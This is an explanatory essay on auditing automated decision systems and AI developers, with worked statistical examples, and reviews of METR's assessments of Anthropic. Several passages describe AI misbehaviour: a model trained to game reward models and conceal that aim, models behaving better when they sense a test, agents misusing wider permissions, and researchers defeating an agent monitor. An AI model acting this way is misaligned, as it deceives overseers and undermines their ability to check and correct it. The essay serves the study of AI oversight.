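Rare harms are harder to detect. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 55% chance of no such case among the first 600. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which is about the state's prescribing pilots in general, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) still leaves patients free to seek legal remedies if the system physically harms them.

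A hospital could not test Marta's system in the same way. Among 500 patients like her who did not have surgery, only one or two would die or become disabled in the first year, too few to show whether the system's estimates were right. The hospital would need records of similar patients over decades. Until it has them, the surgeon has more reason than Nolla's doctors to find out which facts the recommendation depends on.

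## Auditing a system for a regulator or the public

In an audit, someone from outside examines a whole system and reports to a regulator or the public. Marta's surgeon has to advise one patient, but a health regulator that wanted to know whether the hospital's system was fit for use would have to judge its recommendations to all patients, including those who never complained.

An auditor also has more reason to be suspicious than Marta does. An organisation under audit may lose customers, money or its licence if the auditor finds a fault, so it may gain from a false account. It can choose explanations that make a bad system look acceptable.

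Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how little an acceptable explanation proves. Using records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, they simulated several programs that label people as likely or unlikely to reoffend, including one that ranked people by race, one that was always right and one that guessed. Someone could defend 92% of the perfect program's 1,235 decisions with a short reason that fitted public records and didn't mention race, compared with 88% for the racist program and 83% for the guessing one. For 68% of the defendants, there was an acceptable reason for either label.

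Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to be the racist program or the perfect one. If she picks a decision at random and finds that it has an acceptable reason, the chance that the system is racist falls from 50% to 49%.

Collecting all the reasons an operator gives for its decisions helps less than one might hope. Zhou and Joachims found that dishonest reasons often contradicted each other, but honest reasons can too if the operator has simplified them for readers. No obvious cut-off in the level of contradiction separated the two. Zhou and Joachims suggest that auditors use public data on decisions and outcomes to compare possible justifications of their own, instead of giving priority to the operator's.

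### Which evidence answers which question

| Audit question | Evidence that answers it | Use of the system's or operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the system wrong? | Its decisions, compared with what happened | None |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | The same data, split by group | None |
| Does it use a forbidden factor? | Repeat runs in which only that factor changes | May suggest which factors to change |
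| Does it have an aim that no test has triggered? | Possibly its internals and training data | May suggest where to look |

Outcome data can be hard to get. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor may have to look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, or ask the lender to approve a random sample of borderline cases. A better explanation of the refusals would not provide this data.

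### An audit of stopped benefit payments

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to stop payments on claims that look fraudulent. An auditor picks 1,000 claims at random from people born in the country and 1,000 from people born abroad. She investigates all of them, so she knows which are honest. Each group turns out to have 900 honest claims and 100 fraudulent ones, and the program stopped 80 of the fraudulent claims in each. It treated honest people very differently:

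| Honest claims that the program stopped | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| With complete documents | 24 of 800 (3%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| With missing documents | 21 of 100 (21%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All honest claims | 45 of 900 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |

An honest person born abroad is three times as likely to lose their payments. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. With samples of this size, the true gap is probably between 7 and 13 percentage points.

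The office's letters to these people give respectable reasons, such as missing documents or a recent change of address. The auditor doesn't need these reasons to calculate the rates in the table, which are 5% and 15% whether the reasons are true, mistaken or invented.

The office might reply that the letters explain the gap, because people born abroad more often have documents missing. She can test this too, but she needs the claim files rather than the letters. If the program had treated people born abroad like everyone else with the same documents, it would have stopped 3% of 600 claims and 21% of 300, or 18 + 63 = 81. It stopped 135. Missing documents therefore account for 36 of the 90 extra stops, and the other 54 need a different justification.

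These figures don't show whether the program uses birthplace. To find out, the auditor can rerun the 60 stopped claims from people born abroad with complete documents, changing only the birthplace. If the program now lets 50 of them through, it stopped those 50 because of birthplace. If it still stops all 60, it may be using something correlated with birthplace, such as a foreign bank account, and she can change that next. Whether the gap is illegal depends on which law applies, since some laws forbid harmful effects and others forbid only intentional discrimination.

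### Justifying the system instead of explaining the decision

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the debate about AI and accountability focuses too much on explaining single decisions. In their view, an institution is accountable when it must justify to someone with real powers of oversight and enforcement how it designed and used its whole decision procedure. They consider explaining the rules useful only if it helps to justify them. They want institutions to give these justifications to regulators, who can have the information, staff and powers that a rejected applicant lacks.

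In 2020, during the pandemic, automated calculations replaced final exams for many school students in the UK. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recounts that the calculations took schools' expected performance into account, which lowered grades at underperforming schools. A student could have received a completely faithful explanation, that her school's expected performance had lowered her grade, and still have asked why anyone thought this was fair.

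Taylor doubts that people can always get the explanations they have good moral reasons to want. They may want to judge whether a decision was fair, get a different result next time, or foresee wider harm to society. For each of these, they need to know which factors made a difference, which may be difficult or impossible to extract from an opaque system. Taylor argues that this threatens the claim that people have a right to such explanations, because the case for a right has to outweigh the burden of fulfilling it. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

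The benefits audit supports this view on fairness, because the auditor found the gap without knowing how the program worked. An outcome audit is less useful to a claimant who wants her payments back. She may learn that the program is wrong about 15% of honest people like her, but not which entry in her own file to correct.

Outcome tests are also bad at finding rare failures. Suppose an AI agent does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks. An auditor who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If customers then give it 10 million tasks, they can expect about 100 disasters.

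Failures that depend on future conditions are even harder to audit, because auditors can't count failures that haven't happened yet. An agent might behave well while it has few permissions and misuse them once it has more. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to a summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR warned in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that awareness of being tested might weaken such assessments.

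Gillis and Simons partly answer this objection, because the justification they ask for covers design choices as well as results. Before the model has done any harm, a regulator could ask a developer what it rewarded during training and why. The regulator would then need a way to check whether training had produced an aim that nobody intended.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such an aim (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a *reward model*, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented a list of flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing these flaws. Then they trained it to exploit most of them.

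The model also began to exploit listed flaws that this second stage of training had left out. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause, without knowing the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could talk to the model, examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

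Each kind of evidence contributed something different:

- *Explanations.* Asking the model about its aims was not enough, because it had learned to hide them. It was less guarded outside its usual role. When researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, it could give away what it knew about the flaws.
- *Training data.* Searches turned up the documents about reward models. An auditor who had noticed chocolate in odd recipes could then see what connected this habit to the model's others.
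- *Internals.* Teams used sparse autoencoders, the tool described earlier that breaks a model's internal state into features, and found features related to the flaws in reward models.

The experiment can't show whether access to internals or to training data mattered more, because each successful team had both. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could have been bad luck. The search was probably easier than a real one, since the researchers had planted documents that almost stated the answer. A real model might acquire an unwanted aim from millions of small rewards that no document describes, and its auditors would not know whether there was anything to find.

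A model that passes an audit conducted only through conversation may have an aim that auditors with more access would discover. Anyone reading an audit of an AI developer should therefore check what access the auditors had before reading their conclusions.

### What outside reviewers of AI developers can check

METR had unusually deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks on the study, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also provided training metrics, figures on computing power, and test scores for unreleased models, according to a METR passage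 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR could base this estimate on test scores and computing records, without believing anything a model wrote about itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, and that METR treated this as very loose evidence. But METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to trust that Anthropic's records were accurate and complete.

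The public has to take much more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the published text whether each redaction served that purpose. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where material is missing but not what it contained.

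A second review, published on the same day, shows what an auditor can gain from seeing private documents. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

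The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had only the public version could not have discovered the private doubts, however carefully they read it.

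An audit can be free of redactions and still be limited by what the auditors were shown. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether the company's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was right.

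Checking the argument can still be worthwhile. In May 2026 METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that a survey of how people used the model had a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

Reviewers can verify more when they can run or attack a system themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, so METR could compare what the models wrote with what they did. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An attack that gets past a monitor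 proves that the monitor has a weakness, whatever the developer or the model has said about it.

A developer can also give reviewers a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. This is close to the kind of justification Gillis and Simons want, provided it goes to a regulator with the power to act on it.

An outsider with enough access could test some of the claims such a case might include. If a developer claims that it can halt any job within a minute and that its training runs have no internet access, a reviewer could time a halt and try to open a connection from inside a training environment. A claim that the model has no hidden aim would be much harder to test, and the model's own denial would be very weak evidence.

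More audits should follow soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. These promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

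The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors could check this against network logs and permission records, provided the models can't edit them. They could also plant a tempting but forbidden file and see whether an agent opens it. To look for hidden aims, they would need the kind of access that the three successful teams had, and they might still find nothing.

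The new auditors will work for the companies that hire them, which gives them a reason not to be too critical. OpenAI has announced its support for a California bill on standards for AI auditors, and such standards might help. Government evaluators may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre for AI safety, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

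Gillis and Simons quote a warning that institutions of accountability can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses". An audit could do this if the public saw a reassuring verdict and never learned how little the auditor had examined. A published audit should at least list which models the auditor ran, which records the auditor saw, what the company refused to provide and which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

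Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it redacted. Members of Congress could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence behind them. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions as a condition of its access, but Congress can compel a company to hand over documents and can question its executives under oath.
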